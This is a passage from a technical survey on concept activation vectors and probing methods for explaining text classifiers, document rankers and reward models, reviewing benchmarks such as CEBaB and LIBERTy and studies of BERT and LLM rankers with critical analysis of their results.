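With text, people can make these changes by hand. Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, built a benchmark from 2,299 restaurant reviews by having crowdworkers rewrite each one to change one aspect (food, service, ambiance or noise) and nothing else. In a simplified example, readers give four stars to a review that praises the lobster and the decor but complains about a rude waiter. They give it two stars when the edited review calls the lobster terrible. The benchmark has 15,089 texts, and for 99% of the edits, most of the five people who checked the text agreed that the aspect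 had changed as intended.

The researchers trained language models to predict the star rating, then ran each model on both versions of a review and measured the effect of the edit as the difference between the two outputs. In a BERT model, changing the food from bad to good raised the predicted rating by 1.90 stars on average, and changing the noise from bad to good raised it by 0.75. These effects were close to the changes in human ratings, which were 1.84 and 0.72.

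The edits are not perfectly repeatable. In 176 pairs of texts, two workers had rewritten the same review with the same goal. In most of the pairs whose ratings could be compared, the two ratings differed by no more than one star. This variation is modest, but it is comparable to the average effect of changing the noise level.

An explanation method has to predict the measured effect without seeing the edited review. Because the output is a list of five probabilities, one per star rating, both the true effect and the prediction are vectors. Abraham and colleagues measured the error in three ways. The direction error is 1 minus the cosine similarity, so it is 0 for the right direction and 1 for a right angle. The size error is the difference between the two lengths. The overall error is the distance between the two vectors. The results for BERT were:

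| Method | Direction error | Size error | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random prediction | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| Substitute review | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| Regression on aspect labels | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Removing the concept | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| TCAV | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| ConceptSHAP | 1.11 | 0.56 | 1.25 |

The substitute-review method is a deliberately simple baseline. To predict how the model's output would change if a review described bad food, it finds another customer's review with bad food and otherwise the same aspect ratings, and compares the model's outputs for the two reviews. It beat TCAV in all three columns. TCAV's direction error was between 0.99 and 1.02 for all four models tested, with two, three or five rating classes, which is no better than random.

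Abraham and colleagues do not settle on a cause, but their adaptation of TCAV is probably a large part of it. They trained the vector for food to separate reviews that mention the food, favourably or not, from reviews that don't, so it represents whether a review mentions the food, not whether it praises it. The prediction also does not depend on what the edit is meant to achieve. If a review does not mention the food, adding praise raises the rating and adding a complaint lowers it, but TCAV makes the same prediction for both. If the two effects are exactly opposite and the prediction has a cosine similarity of 0.4 with one, it has a cosine similarity of −0.4 with the other. The direction errors are then 0.6 and 1.4, which average to 1.

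TCAV's predictions were also apparently far too small. Its overall error and size error were nearly equal, at 0.82 and 0.78 for five classes, 0.56 and 0.55 for three, and 0.31 and 0.30 for two. The two errors are exactly equal for a method that always predicts no change, because both are then the length of the true effect. The adaptation used the raw sensitivity, squeezed to between −1 and 1, without multiplying it by the distance that a typical edit moves the embedding.

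The benchmark is therefore a poor test of a concept vector that is trained to separate praise from complaints and applied with a realistic step length. It does show that an ordinary sensitivity cannot be used as an estimate of the effect of a real edit. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was also uneven, because the substitute-review and regression methods were given the intended change and used predicted labels for every aspect.

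INLP removes a concept from the embedding by repeatedly training linear classifiers to find it and deleting the directions they use. It then compares the model's outputs before and after the removal. Its prediction depends on what the review contains, since deleting praise changes the output differently from deleting a complaint. That may be why INLP got the direction right more often than TCAV, although both start from linear classifiers. INLP was still unreliable, and its direction error was 1.00 for another language model, GPT-2, with five rating classes.

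### Texts with more complicated causes

Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) designed *LIBERTy* as a successor to CEBaB, with longer texts and more concepts. They consider human edits only an approximate answer key, because an editor changes the wording of one aspect but not the things that aspect would have influenced in reality. In their benchmark, a set of equations determines how concepts influence each other, and GPT-4o writes the text from the resulting values. The three datasets are interviews with nurses, forum posts by patients and personal statements by job applicants.

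To change a concept, the researchers give it a new value, recalculate everything that depends on it, and have GPT-4o rewrite the text with the same outline and personal background details. In one pair of interviews, changing the nurse from male to female also moves her from psychiatry to intensive care, because gender influences department in the equations. The measured effect therefore includes indirect effects. A person editing the interview by hand would probably have left the department unchanged.

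One of their measures, order-faithfulness, avoids the problem of scale. It is the share of all concept pairs in which the method ranks the more influential concept first, so random ordering gives 0.5 on average. Toker and colleagues tested TCAV's concept vectors together with ConceptSHAP. The average score on three models was between 0.33 and 0.46 in each dataset, lower than for any other method in the comparison.

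These averages are consistent with guessing and do not show that the method reliably reverses the order. Each dataset has only seven or eight concepts, and a random ordering of seven concepts often scores as low as 0.33. The results also test the vectors and the scoring together, so the fault could lie in either. ConceptSHAP measures how much a concept contributes to good predictions, while the answer key measures how far the output moves when the concept changes, so a concept can score high on one and low on the other.

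The best method again used real texts for comparison. It finds the three most similar texts that have the desired value of the concept, and measures how the model's output for them differs from its output for the original. It computes similarity from the embeddings of a model trained on the same prediction task. On the three models used for ConceptSHAP, it ordered 84% to 92% of the pairs correctly on average, depending on the dataset.

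Having a language model rewrite the text did less well than this. That reverses a 2023 result by Gat and colleagues, who, according to Toker and colleagues, found that such rewrites gave the best explanations on CEBaB. Toker and colleagues suggest that the rewrites did well there because they resembled the human edits used as the answer key. The two benchmarks also measure different things, since only one holds the remaining concepts fixed.

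An analyst of a ranker has to make the same choice. Suppose a public office rewrites its plain advice in official wording, and the new version is longer. The analyst should compare versions of equal length to test whether the official wording itself raises the page's rank, but let the length change to test whether the whole rewrite will raise it. The result of one test can't be used to check whether the result of the other is correct.

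### Sentiment and emotion in toxicity classifiers

Analysts usually have no known correct answers to check their results against. In *Towards Procedural Fairness*, Nejadgholi, Balkır and colleagues (2022) used TCAV to study a public classifier that rates online comments for toxicity and for specific types of toxicity, such as insults, threats and obscenity. They wanted to know whether the classifier used negative sentiment, and whether it did so in the same way for comments about different groups of people.

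The concept sets came from one short template, "They are ___", completed with 100 adjectives for each of five levels of sentiment, so the sentences differed in little besides the adjective. Each level had 100 vectors, each the average [CLS] embedding of 50 sentences. TCAV scores were calculated over 1,000 random tweets.

Very negative adjectives had a mean score of 0.87 for general toxicity and 0.92 for insults. They scored 0 or 0.01 for the other types of toxicity, and neutral and positive adjectives scored 0 for every label. Two control concepts gave the expected results. Swear words in the same template scored 0.88 for toxicity and 0.75 for obscenity, and random tweets scored 0 for every label.

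That last result is a reason to be cautious about the zeros. A meaningless concept should score about 0.5 if its vectors point in random directions. This one scored 0 because the researchers averaged the concept embeddings without subtracting the average of a comparison set. Embeddings from one network tend to share a large component, which then appears in every concept vector. If a step along that component lowers a label's output, a concept scores above 0 only when its own effect outweighs that drop.

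Suppose that for "obscene" the shared component contributes −0.3 to the sensitivity and very negative wording contributes 0.2. The total is −0.1, so the input counts as 0, even though negative wording raises the output. Subtracting the average embedding of the neutral sentences would remove the shared component, and the input would count as 1. We therefore can't conclude from the zeros that sentiment has no influence on the other labels. The high scores are more convincing, because the neutral sentences used the same template and scored 0.

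A direct test on one example is consistent with this. The classifier gave "I saw these people." a toxicity probability of 0.01. Adding "They are terrible." raised it to 0.56, and adding "They are wonderful." left it at 0.01.

When the researchers replaced "They" with the name of a social group, some labels became sensitive to neutral and even positive adjectives. They conclude that the group's name has more influence than the sentiment. This is plausible, but a vector built from sentences such as "women are kind" contains both the group and the adjective. A high score could come entirely from the name, so it would not show that the classifier misclassifies praise. Subtracting sentences about the same group with neutral adjectives would separate the effect of the name from that of the adjective.

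In a follow-up study, *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships* (2023), Nejadgholi, Kiritchenko and colleagues tested whether classifiers rely too much on negative emotion. A classifier that does would flag a victim's account of abuse as abusive. They compared Jigsaw, Civil Comments and TweetEval, three public classifiers named after their training data. The concept was a negative description of a protected group, such as "disgusting" applied to immigrants.

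They had a partial answer key from an existing test set, which contains 140 hateful sentences that describe a group in this way and 140 that object to such descriptions. For each classifier, they averaged its accuracy over every possible decision threshold and subtracted the average from 1. A classifier that responds only to the negative description gives both kinds of sentence the same output, so it is right half the time at any threshold and scores 0.50. TweetEval scored 0.50, Civil Comments 0.41 and Jigsaw 0.40.

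To obtain the concept vectors, the researchers trained linear classifiers on short sentences that combined the groups with 368 words for anger and disgust. Besides the usual TCAV score, they used a second measure, the sum of the positive sensitivities divided by the number of inputs. For sensitivities of 0.5, 0.1 and −2, the TCAV score is 0.67 and the new measure is 0.2. They report that the concept-based measures lead to similar conclusions about the classifiers as the test set does, without requiring labelled sentences.

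This is encouraging, but the test covers only three classifiers, and two are almost tied. A measure unrelated to the truth would pick out TweetEval one time in three. Sensitivities also depend on the scale of a classifier's outputs. If one classifier's logits were all twice as large as another's, its sensitivities would be too, even if both ordered all comments identically. Dividing by the spread of each classifier's outputs, as Rahman and colleagues did for the skin-cancer networks, would make the comparison fairer. The new measure also ignores negative sensitivities, so it would miss a concept that strongly lowers the output for many comments.

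### Edited passages in place of pictures

The caption experiment can easily be adapted to rankers. In the retrievers described in the first section, researchers planted a preference for "[X]" by putting it in front of 90% of the relevant documents during training. An analyst could learn a concept vector for "[X]" from passages with and without the mark, then check whether its measured influence is larger in those retrievers than in ones trained with the mark on half of all documents. The tests with matched examples and shuffled labels can be adapted too. An analyst could train one small ranker to prefer instructions among documents on the same topic and of the same length, and another on random relevance labels. A useful method should find that the instruction concept has a large influence on the first ranker and almost none on the second.

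Text can't be checked at a glance the way pictures can, but edits to it are easier to make and inspect. The melanoma researchers needed an image generator to edit images, and increasing one feature often changed others. With text, a person can rewrite a sentence and show exactly which words changed. Even so, many workers in CEBaB had to replace most of a review's characters to change one aspect.

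For a ranker, the analyst can score both versions of a passage for the same query and compare the change in score with the change the concept vector predicts. In a dot-product dual encoder, this is a test only with new passages, because the predicted and actual changes must agree for the passages that define a mean-difference vector. With the averages (4, 1) and (1, 1) and the query (2, 1) from the earlier example, both changes are 6.

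If rewriting a new set of passages as instructions moves their activations by (2, −1) on average, their scores rise by only 3, half the 6 that the vector predicts. Testing on the original passages could not have shown this error. In the earlier layers of a cross-encoder, such a test can show an error, because the score need not change in proportion to the activation.

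## Which concepts can be read out of ranking models

No published study appears to have run the complete TCAV procedure, from concept set to significance test, on a document ranker. The nearest evidence comes from studies that read concepts out of a ranker's internal representations without changing the ranker. The most similar study is the one on film recommendation by Göpfert and colleagues.

### Film attributes in a recommender

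The data came from MovieLens, a public collection of 20 million film ratings. Its 138,000 users also tagged 27,000 films with terms such as "funny", "quirky" and "thought-provoking". Göpfert and colleagues call these soft attributes because no catalogue defines which films have them and users disagree about which do. They trained recommenders on the ratings alone, then learned a concept vector for each of 164 frequent tags. For "violent", the concept set contains films that users tagged "violent", and the comparison set contains films that the same users tagged with something else.

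The film embeddings come only from ratings, so any concept that can be read from them must reflect who liked which films. Göpfert and colleagues checked this with an artificial tag for whether a film came out in an odd or even year, which should be unrelated to taste. The vectors for this tag were right only 51% to 53% of the time. A text ranker, however, usually starts from a language model that already represents many properties of a text, so a concept that can be read from it may not help with ranking.

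Users also apply tags at different thresholds. Suppose two users agree that three films have violence levels of 2, 5 and 8, but one tags the last two as violent and the other tags only the last. A yes-or-no classifier then gets contradictory labels for the middle film. Göpfert and colleagues avoid this by turning each user's tags into ordered pairs, in which a tagged film should score higher than one the same user left untagged. The first user's tags give 5 > 2 and 8 > 2, the second user's give 8 > 2 and 8 > 5, and all of these pairs are consistent.

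For each pair, training reduces

log(1 + e^−(s₁ − s₂)),

where s₁ and s₂ are the dot products of the concept vector with the embeddings of the tagged and the untagged film. The loss is 0.31 if the tagged film is 1 ahead and 1.31 if it is 1 behind. It depends only on how far apart the two films lie along the vector, which is also what determines a concept's contribution to the gap between two documents. The method would therefore suit a ranker well. Annotators could say which of two passages is more formal without having to agree on where formality begins.

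On held-out tags, the vectors learned from pairs ordered 80.3% of pairs correctly, while logistic regression on yes-or-no labels was 72.7% accurate. These figures measure different things, so they don't show that learning from pairs is better. If the scores of tagged and untagged films followed two normal curves 1.2 standard deviations apart, the best threshold would classify 73% of films correctly, and the same scores would order 80% of pairs correctly.

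Simulated data allow a fairer comparison because the true level of each attribute is known. In the simulation, the films' positions along the vector had a rank correlation with the true levels of 0.67 when the vector came from pairs and 0.57 when it came from labels. Pairs had an equally large advantage when all simulated users applied the same threshold, so disagreement about thresholds can't be the main reason for it.

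Göpfert and colleagues also compared the vectors with direct human judgements. In the SoftAttributes dataset, 100 people judged whether films they had seen were more violent, less violent or about as violent as a reference film, and made similar comparisons for 59 other attributes. The researchers counted the comparisons on which a vector agreed with a person, subtracted the disagreements and divided by the total, giving double weight to large differences. The MovieLens vectors scored only 0.20 when learned from pairs and 0.23 when learned from labels, or about 60% agreement on the weighted comparisons. Vectors trained on some raters' comparisons and tested on other raters scored 0.52, or 76% agreement, though on a larger set of attributes. A vector can therefore predict a tag fairly well but still poorly match what people mean by it. The same could happen to a vector for "official-sounding"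 that an analyst learns from website categories.

### When a word has several meanings

One user may use "funny" to mean slapstick and another to mean dry political satire, and a single vector would blend the two senses. To separate them, Göpfert and colleagues divide the users into groups and learn one vector per group. They then move each user to the group whose vector best orders that user's films, and repeat until the groups stop changing.

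To test the procedure they needed tags whose senses they knew, so they made some. They merged "zombies", "ghosts" and "vampires" into one tag, "monsters", with each user keeping only one of the three meanings. The share of pairs in the right order was:

| Tag | One vector | Several vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Monsters (merged) | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Relationship (merged) | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Horror (genre) | 0.79 | 0.83 |
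| Romance (genre) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Odd year (control) | 0.51 | 0.59 |

The last row is a control with nothing to learn. Using several vectors still raised its score by about 0.09, because each user could be matched with whichever vector happened to fit, so that much of any gain in the other rows can be discounted. The merged tags gained about twice as much, which is good evidence that the procedure recovers real differences in meaning. The genres gained less than the control, so they give no sign of multiple senses.

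On the SoftAttributes judgements, using several vectors raised the agreement score from 0.20 to 0.39. Some of this gain is doubtful, because the researchers chose the best-fitting vector for each rater using the same comparisons they then scored it on.

### Using the vectors to refine results

A recommender can use these vectors to respond to requests such as "funnier" or "less violent". It adds a multiple of the concept vector to the user's embedding, or subtracts one, and ranks the films again. Suppose the user's embedding is (1, 2) and the vector for "funny" is (1, 0). A film at (3, 1) scores 5 and a film at (1, 3) scores 7. If the user asks for something funnier and the system adds twice the vector, the embedding becomes (3, 2) and the scores become 11 and 9. Each film's score rises by twice its component along the vector, so the funnier film now ranks first.

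Göpfert and colleagues tried this on simulated users, who looked at a short list of films and either accepted one or asked for more or less of an attribute. The lists improved over successive requests and then levelled off. In the simulation based on MovieLens, however, the users' idea of "funny" was defined by the system's own vector. The result shows that moving along a vector steers the ranking efficiently when the system's vector matches what the user means, and the modest agreement with human raters suggests that it often won't. Ben-Shaul and Basin's 2024 patent application, *Concept Refinement Using Concept Activation Vectors*, describes the same step for search. The system learns a vector from items that have a feature and items that lack it, then uses it to modify the query vector before searching again.

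### Matching signals in BERT rankers

Studies of text rankers have mostly trained probes to find the quantities that older search engines calculated, such as how often the query's words occur in a document, rather than tone or style. Examples of these quantities are easier to label than examples of visual concepts. A few lines of code can count the query's words exactly in any number of query-document pairs, whereas Kim and colleagues needed people to pick out striped pictures.

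Wallat, Beringer and colleagues (2023), in *Probing BERT for Ranking Abilities*, probed every layer of two cross-encoders built on BERT, one trained to rank passages and one to rank whole documents. They used 60,000 query-passage pairs and four targets:

- the BM25 score, which measures word overlap
- semantic similarity, calculated from an older set of word vectors
- the names of people, places and other entities
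- links between different mentions of the same entity, such as "trump" in the query and "the former president" in the passage

Besides accuracy, they measured how easily a probe could extract the information. They trained the probe on a small part of the data, had it predict the next part, then added that part to the training data and repeated. They then counted the bits needed to record the correct answers given the probe's predictions. BM25 scores were divided into ten equally sized bins, so without any information each answer takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. If the probe gives the right bin a probability of one half, each answer takes 1 bit, and the data are compressed by a factor of 3.3. A probe that needs many examples before it predicts well achieves less compression, even if its final accuracy is high.

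BM25 was easiest to read from layers 5 and 6 of 12, and semantic similarity from layer 4. Both became harder to read in later layers, with a steep drop for BM25 at the last one. Wallat and colleagues also probed BERT before any training on ranking. Its accuracy on BM25 was only slightly lower than the rankers', but the passage ranker's compression was markedly higher than BERT's. Training on ranking thus seems to have made word overlap easier to extract rather than introduced it. Links between mentions also became easier to read, but entity names did not.

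These probes were small neural networks with their own token weighting. They can find information that no single direction in the embedding carries, so their success doesn't guarantee that a concept vector for BM25 would work.

Wallat and colleagues then trained new rankers with an extra task at a chosen layer. Predicting BM25 at layer 6 raised nDCG@10 (nDCG for the top ten results) on one test set from 0.674 to 0.689, whereas the same task at layer 12 lowered it to 0.668. Recognising entity names at layer 4 raised it to 0.705, the only statistically significant change of the three. Ranking training had not improved the model's encoding of entity names, so a ranker may benefit from learning a concept that is hard to find in it.

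### Search features in language-model rankers

In *Probing Ranking LLMs*, Chowdhury, Nijasure and Allan (2025) extended this work to much larger models. They examined four rankers with 6.9 to 13 billion parameters, two built on Llama 2, one on Llama 3.1 and one on Pythia. All four score one passage at a time and were trained on MS MARCO, a large set of real search queries and passages. For each layer, the researchers averaged the activations over all tokens, used linear regression to predict each of 19 classical features from the averages, and measured success by R² on new data.

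Four features reached an R² above 0.85 in the smaller Llama 2 ranker:

- the number of query words that occur in the passage
- the share of query words that occur in it
- the average frequency of the query words, relative to the passage's length
- the variance of the query words' TF-IDF weights, which multiply a word's frequency by its rarity

The first two reached 0.95 to 0.98 in all four rankers. The regressions could not recover features such as passage length, the total count of query words, the sum and maximum of the TF-IDF weights, and BM25.

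Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that the missing features, in their present form, are not important to the ranker, but some of the results make that doubtful. The ranker appeared to encode the average relative frequency of the query words but not the sum. For any one query, the sum is the average multiplied by the number of query words, so a regression that recovers one should recover much of the other. The failure to find the sum may therefore be due to the probe rather than the ranker.

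BM25 scores depend on how rare each word is, and the researchers calculated rarity within the 100 passages they had retrieved for each query. A word that appears in all 100 counts as common, however rare it is elsewhere. The ranker processes one passage at a time, without access to the other 99, so it can't calculate rarity this way. This can't fully explain the BM25 result, because the variance of the TF-IDF weights depends on the same calculation and was easy to find. Still, the result doesn't rule out that rankers compute something like ordinary BM25. Wallat and colleagues' probes suggest that they do, and *Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25* (2025), a circuit study, argues the same for a smaller model.

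Success at predicting the number of matching words is limited evidence that the ranker encodes it, because a probe could predict that number fairly well from query length alone. A passage can't contain more of the query's words than the query has, and these passages all came from a word-matching search, so most of them probably contain most of the words. The share of matching words is better evidence, since a longer query does not automatically raise it. Chowdhury and colleagues also report that the ranker encodes the sum of three features that it encodes individually. This follows from the method, because if a linear regression can recover each of three quantities, another can recover their sum.

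The researchers repeated the probing on data unfamiliar to the rankers, using scientific papers and questions from Stack Overflow, a programming forum. Results were much the same for three of the rankers. In the largest, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, passage length and the total and average counts of query words could be read out on MS MARCO but not on the new data. The researchers suspect that this model overfitted to MS MARCO. That is possible, but only one of the four models showed this pattern, and its ranking quality on MS MARCO was almost identical to that of a smaller related model. Either way, an analyst who learns a concept vector from one collection should check it on the collection where the ranker will be used.

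They also tested whether the activations picked out by the probes matter for the ranking. They used approximate Shapley values to estimate how much each group of activations in the last layer contributed to nDCG. The groups the probes had picked out ranked in the 95th percentile for 79 of 100 query-document pairs in the smaller Llama 2 model and 84 of 100 in the larger. The probes are therefore unlikely to have picked out activations that are irrelevant to the ranking. This does not show that the ranker uses the features, because one activation can carry several kinds of information and the score may depend on another of them.

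Token position is another complication, as it was for the vision transformers in the skin-cancer tests. The probes use an average over all tokens, but these rankers compute their score from only the last one.

### Where relevance forms in a cross-encoder

The most detailed account of where matching happens is *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?* (late 2026). In it, Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues studied three cross-encoders on web searches like those in their training data and on six other collections, including medical and financial ones. They examined the attention heads, through which each token draws information from other tokens. They avoided probes because it is hard to connect a probe's success to what the model does.

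Researchers compared how strongly query words and passage words attend to each other in each attention head when the passage is relevant and when it is random. Some heads focus much more sharply on a few words when the passage is relevant. In the early and middle layers, these heads mostly link identical words. Heads that link different words with related meanings appear in later layers, after the token representations have incorporated context. This order was the same in all three models and on unfamiliar collections.

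This seems to contradict the earlier finding that semantic similarity is easiest to read at layer 4, slightly before BM25. But Wallat and colleagues calculated similarity by averaging fixed word vectors, which ignore context, so a ranker would not need its later layers to represent it. Also, the layer where a quantity is easiest to read may not be the layer that computes it.

After the matching, information about relevance collects in the query's tokens and reaches [CLS] in the last few layers, though the timing varies by model. Vast and colleagues applied each model's scoring head to the [CLS] activation of every layer. Relevant and irrelevant passages scored alike until about layer 7 in the compact 12-layer MiniLM and until about layer 18 in the 24-layer MonoBERT-large. In the 12-layer MonoBERT-base, the score was already close to the final prediction from about layer 3.

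A scoring head trained on the last layer may score earlier layers inaccurately, so they also used linear discriminant analysis, described earlier, to compute a concept vector for relevance itself. In MiniLM, this vector separated relevant passages from the others better with each layer, whether it was computed from the [CLS], query or passage tokens. In the two MonoBERT models, only the [CLS] vector improved steadily. Passages that BM25 had retrieved but people had judged irrelevant were harder to separate from relevant ones than random passages were, especially on unfamiliar collections, and the separation appeared in later layers. Vast and colleagues infer that cross-encoders rely more on exact word matches when the subject is unfamiliar.

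The best layer and tokens for learning a concept activation vector depend on the concept. An early [CLS] activation contains little information about how well a passage matches a query, while the activations of query and passage tokens in the middle layers may contain a good deal.

MonoBERT-base also shows that a model may not need information that can be read from its activations. Its [CLS] activation indicates relevance from about layer 3. Yet when the researchers stopped [CLS] from receiving information from the other tokens, ranking quality hardly fell unless the block extended into the last few layers. [CLS] could evidently get the information it needed in the later layers, though the model may normally use the early signal.

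### Controls for a probe

A probe's score is hard to interpret without something to compare it with. Several comparisons are possible, and each one addresses a different doubt:

| Control | What it means if the probe does almost as well |
|---|---|
| Random labels | The probe recognises individual queries or passages |
| A network with random weights | The information comes straight from the wording |
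| The language model before ranking training | The ranker inherited the information |
| A property unrelated to ranking | The method finds patterns where there are none |

If each passage gets its own random label, the control is uninformative, because no probe can predict the labels of new passages and accuracy is always near 50%. A more informative control assigns one random label to each query and gives it to all 100 of the query's passages. If a probe trained on 60 of them then predicts the label of the other 40, it has learned to identify the query. It could predict a real feature in the same way, using the typical value for each query. Putting all passages for a query in either the training data or the test data prevents this.

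Wallat and colleagues compared their rankers with random embeddings and with the original BERT, and so could tell that training on ranking had added little to the accuracy for BM25. Chowdhury and colleagues report no such control. They take the similar results from their four rankers as a sign that models fine-tuned in the same way learn similar features. Without a comparison with the original language models, it is just as possible that all four had these features before fine-tuning.

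Even a probe that passes every control shows only that the information is present, not that the ranker uses it. In a dual encoder, an analyst can go further without changing the ranker by calculating how much the concept contributes to actual score differences between documents. This calculation doesn't work for the inner layers of a cross-encoder. *Reproducing and Extending Causal Insights Into Term Frequency Computation in Neural Rankers* explains that some researchers therefore replace activations inside the ranker and observe how the score changes.

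## What happens when concept directions in a ranker are changed

If a ranker uses a concept, changing the concept's direction in the ranker's activations should change its scores. Researchers have tried removing directions, adding to them, and copying activations from one document to another. The experiments on document rankers cover matching signals and relevance. For concepts of tone, such as formality, the nearest evidence comes from models that score chatbot answers.

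### Removing properties from a dual encoder

In *Causal Probing for Dual Encoders*, Wallat, Hinrichs and Anand (2024) studied TCT-ColBERT, a 12-layer dual encoder that compares embeddings by dot product. At each layer they trained a probe to find a property, removed the property from the activations, and let the remaining layers run as usual. They then measured nDCG on web queries from TREC Deep Learning, a standard test collection.

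For numerical properties such as the BM25 score, the researchers deleted each activation's component along one direction, calculated from the covariance between the activations and the property. After this deletion, no linear regression can predict the property. For a property with only two values, such as "instructions" and "not instructions", this direction is the difference of averages, so the method would delete exactly that concept vector. For categories, they trained a linear classifier while a second procedure searched for the directions whose deletion most worsened the classifier's performance. Deleting one direction made links between mentions of the same entity undetectable to a classifier, and deleting four did the same for the type of question, such as whether it asks for a person or a number. A classifier could still partly detect names of people and places after eight directions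 were deleted.

| Property | Layer where a probe finds it best | Effect of removal on ranking quality |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 score | 9 | Lower, mainly at layers 9 and 10 |
| Importance of a word for the query | 7 | Lower, mainly at layers 9 and 10 |
| Type of question | 10 | Lower, mainly around layers 10 and 11 |
| Names | 4 | Lower at almost every layer |
| Semantic similarity of query and passage | 8 | No substantial effect |
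| Links between mentions | 4 | No substantial effect |

Removing a property at the last layer made little difference, except for names. Deleting a direction v from both final embeddings subtracts the concept contribution defined earlier, (q·v)(d·v), from the score, so the small effect means that these contributions seldom decide the order. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) similarly reports that, for other embedding models, removing a confounding attribute from document embeddings did not harm retrieval of legal or news texts. On one legal collection, nDCG rose slightly, from 0.197 to 0.218.

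Wallat and colleagues conclude that the model relies on matching words more than on matching meaning. Their probe can't support that conclusion, because it uses the average of the query's and the passage's activations. Suppose one coordinate is 1 or −1 in each text, and the texts match when the signs agree. The average is 1 or −1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch. Across all pairs, the mean of these averages is 0 for both matches and mismatches, so there is no linear direction to remove. A linear probe on the averages can only add up what the query and the passage each contribute separately. The direction for semantic similarity therefore doesn't capture the matching, and deleting it gives little evidence about whether the ranker uses meaning.

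The direction deleted for BM25 may likewise represent how many rare words the query contains, because queries with more rare words tend to get higher BM25 scores. The drop in ranking quality shows that the later layers use something along that direction, but it doesn't show that they use word overlap.

The result for names has a different weakness. The researchers checked that deleting random directions did little damage to the probes, but they compared the altered model's ranking quality only with the unaltered model's. Deleting any eight directions might lower ranking quality at many layers.

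When removing a concept has no effect, the result is also hard to interpret if the concept survives in another form. After the removal, small neural networks could still recover word importance from TCT-ColBERT almost as well as before, although linear probes could not. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) shows that a more thorough removal is possible. In its test on short biographies, three kinds of nonlinear probe identified gender at most 3.1 percentage points more often than always guessing the more common gender would, while they still identified the profession 73% to 75% of the time.

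### Steering a language-model ranker

Wang, Chen and Verberne (2026), in *RankSteer*, shifted activations to improve rankings. They used Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which judge one passage at a time by answering "Yes" or "No". The method has two main directions:

- The decision direction is the output weights for "Yes" minus those for "No". Apart from a final normalisation step, the last activation affects the ranking only through its component along this direction.
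- The evidence direction starts as a difference of averages between relevant passages that the model ranked high and irrelevant ones that it ranked low. Five queries with ten passages of each kind were enough. The researchers then subtracted whatever lay along the decision direction.

Before that subtraction, the average absolute cosine similarity between the two directions was only 0.03 to 0.12, compared with about 0.013 for random directions. The subtraction makes it zero by construction. Wang and colleagues infer that the models hold more information about relevance than they use to compute their scores.

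The low similarity doesn't establish this, because the averages include early layers, whose activations still have to pass through most of the network, and the similarity rises towards the output. Scores can also differ widely when the cosine is small. If relevant and irrelevant passages lie 50 units apart and the cosine is 0.1, they are 5 units apart along the decision direction. From the middle layers onwards, the passages for a single query also lie close to a straight line in the plane of the two directions. Their components along the two directions therefore order them in much the same way, and the evidence direction can add information only where passages depart from that line.

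At every layer, steering subtracts a fixed share of the last token's component along each direction. For Llama, the tuned shares were 60% for decision and 16% for evidence. For Qwen they were 25% and −6%, so steering slightly increased the evidence component, and for Mistral they were 40% and zero. A third direction, learned from prompts that call the model a "brilliant" or an "awful" search assistant, slightly adjusts the decision share. The vectors and shares came from the 2019 TREC queries. Wang and colleagues then tested them on the 2020 queries and on eight other collections, with these results for nDCG@10:

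| Model | TREC 2020, before | TREC 2020, after | Other collections, before | Other collections, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.623 | 0.646 | 0.454 | 0.459 |
| Mistral | 0.508 | 0.636 | 0.402 | 0.450 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.616 | 0.659 | 0.333 | 0.407 |

Steering changed the rankings substantially, mostly for the better. Even so, Qwen did worse on the other collections than BM25, which scored 0.436 and had supplied the candidates that Qwen reordered.

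Mistral gained most on TREC without any change along the evidence direction, so the gain must have another source. Subtracting 60% of the decision component at the last layer alone would shrink all scores by the same factor without changing their order. Subtracting it at every layer gives the last layers more weight, because what the last layer adds along the decision direction keeps 40% of its size, while what the layer before it added keeps only 16%. Suppose passage A gains 5 at the second-last layer and 1 at the last, and passage B gains 2 and 3. A leads 6 to 5 without steering, but B leads 1.52 to 1.20 with it. This calculation ignores how later layers respond to the changed activations, but it shows that the order can change without any new evidence about relevance.

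In Llama, steering along the decision direction alone raised nDCG on 38 queries from 0.680 to 0.696. Steering along the evidence direction alone raised it to 0.684, and using both raised it to 0.706. Adding the evidence direction to the decision direction helped in seven of eight such splits. However, each direction's share was apparently tuned on the same queries used in this comparison. Tuning can set an unhelpful direction's share to zero, so the comparison favored using more directions.

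### Adding concepts to a reward model

A reward model is a language model trained to score answers to a prompt, so it is a kind of ranker. Developers use reward models to train chatbots. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) presents a software library for analysing reward models and applies it to Skywork and ArmoRM, which have 8 billion parameters each.

For each of six concepts, the library takes pairs of answers with and without the concept and averages the difference between their final-layer activations. The concept's alignment is the cosine similarity between this vector and the weights of the scoring head. To find the slope, the library adds between −2 and 2 units of the vector to the activation and fits a line to the change in score. For Skywork, the results were:

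| Concept | Alignment | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 | 1.002 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | 0.911 |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 | 0.847 |
| Formality | 0.287 | 0.825 |
| Confidence | 0.261 | 0.766 |
| Hedging | 0.245 | 0.711 |

One unit of agreement raises the score by about one point. For comparison, the scores of preferred and rejected answers differed by 4.5 to 9.4 points on average, depending on the category.

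A linear head gives a nearly straight line for any vector, even a random one. The nearly perfect straight lines therefore don't show that Skywork represents the concepts as directions, although Nadaf takes them as a strong sign that it does. The slope must also equal the alignment times the length of the head's weight vector, and all six slopes are 2.8 to 2.95 times the alignment. The intervention at this layer thus repeats the alignment measurement in different units.

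In ArmoRM, the slope adds information beyond the alignment, because the model combines 19 separate scores using weights that depend on the prompt, while the alignment uses the plain average of the 19 directions. Agreement and helpfulness, for example, have similar alignments (0.074 and 0.080) but slopes of 0.0034 and 0.0079. ArmoRM's slopes are much smaller than Skywork's mainly because its scores are on a smaller scale, with average differences between preferred and rejected answers of only 0.02 to 0.10.

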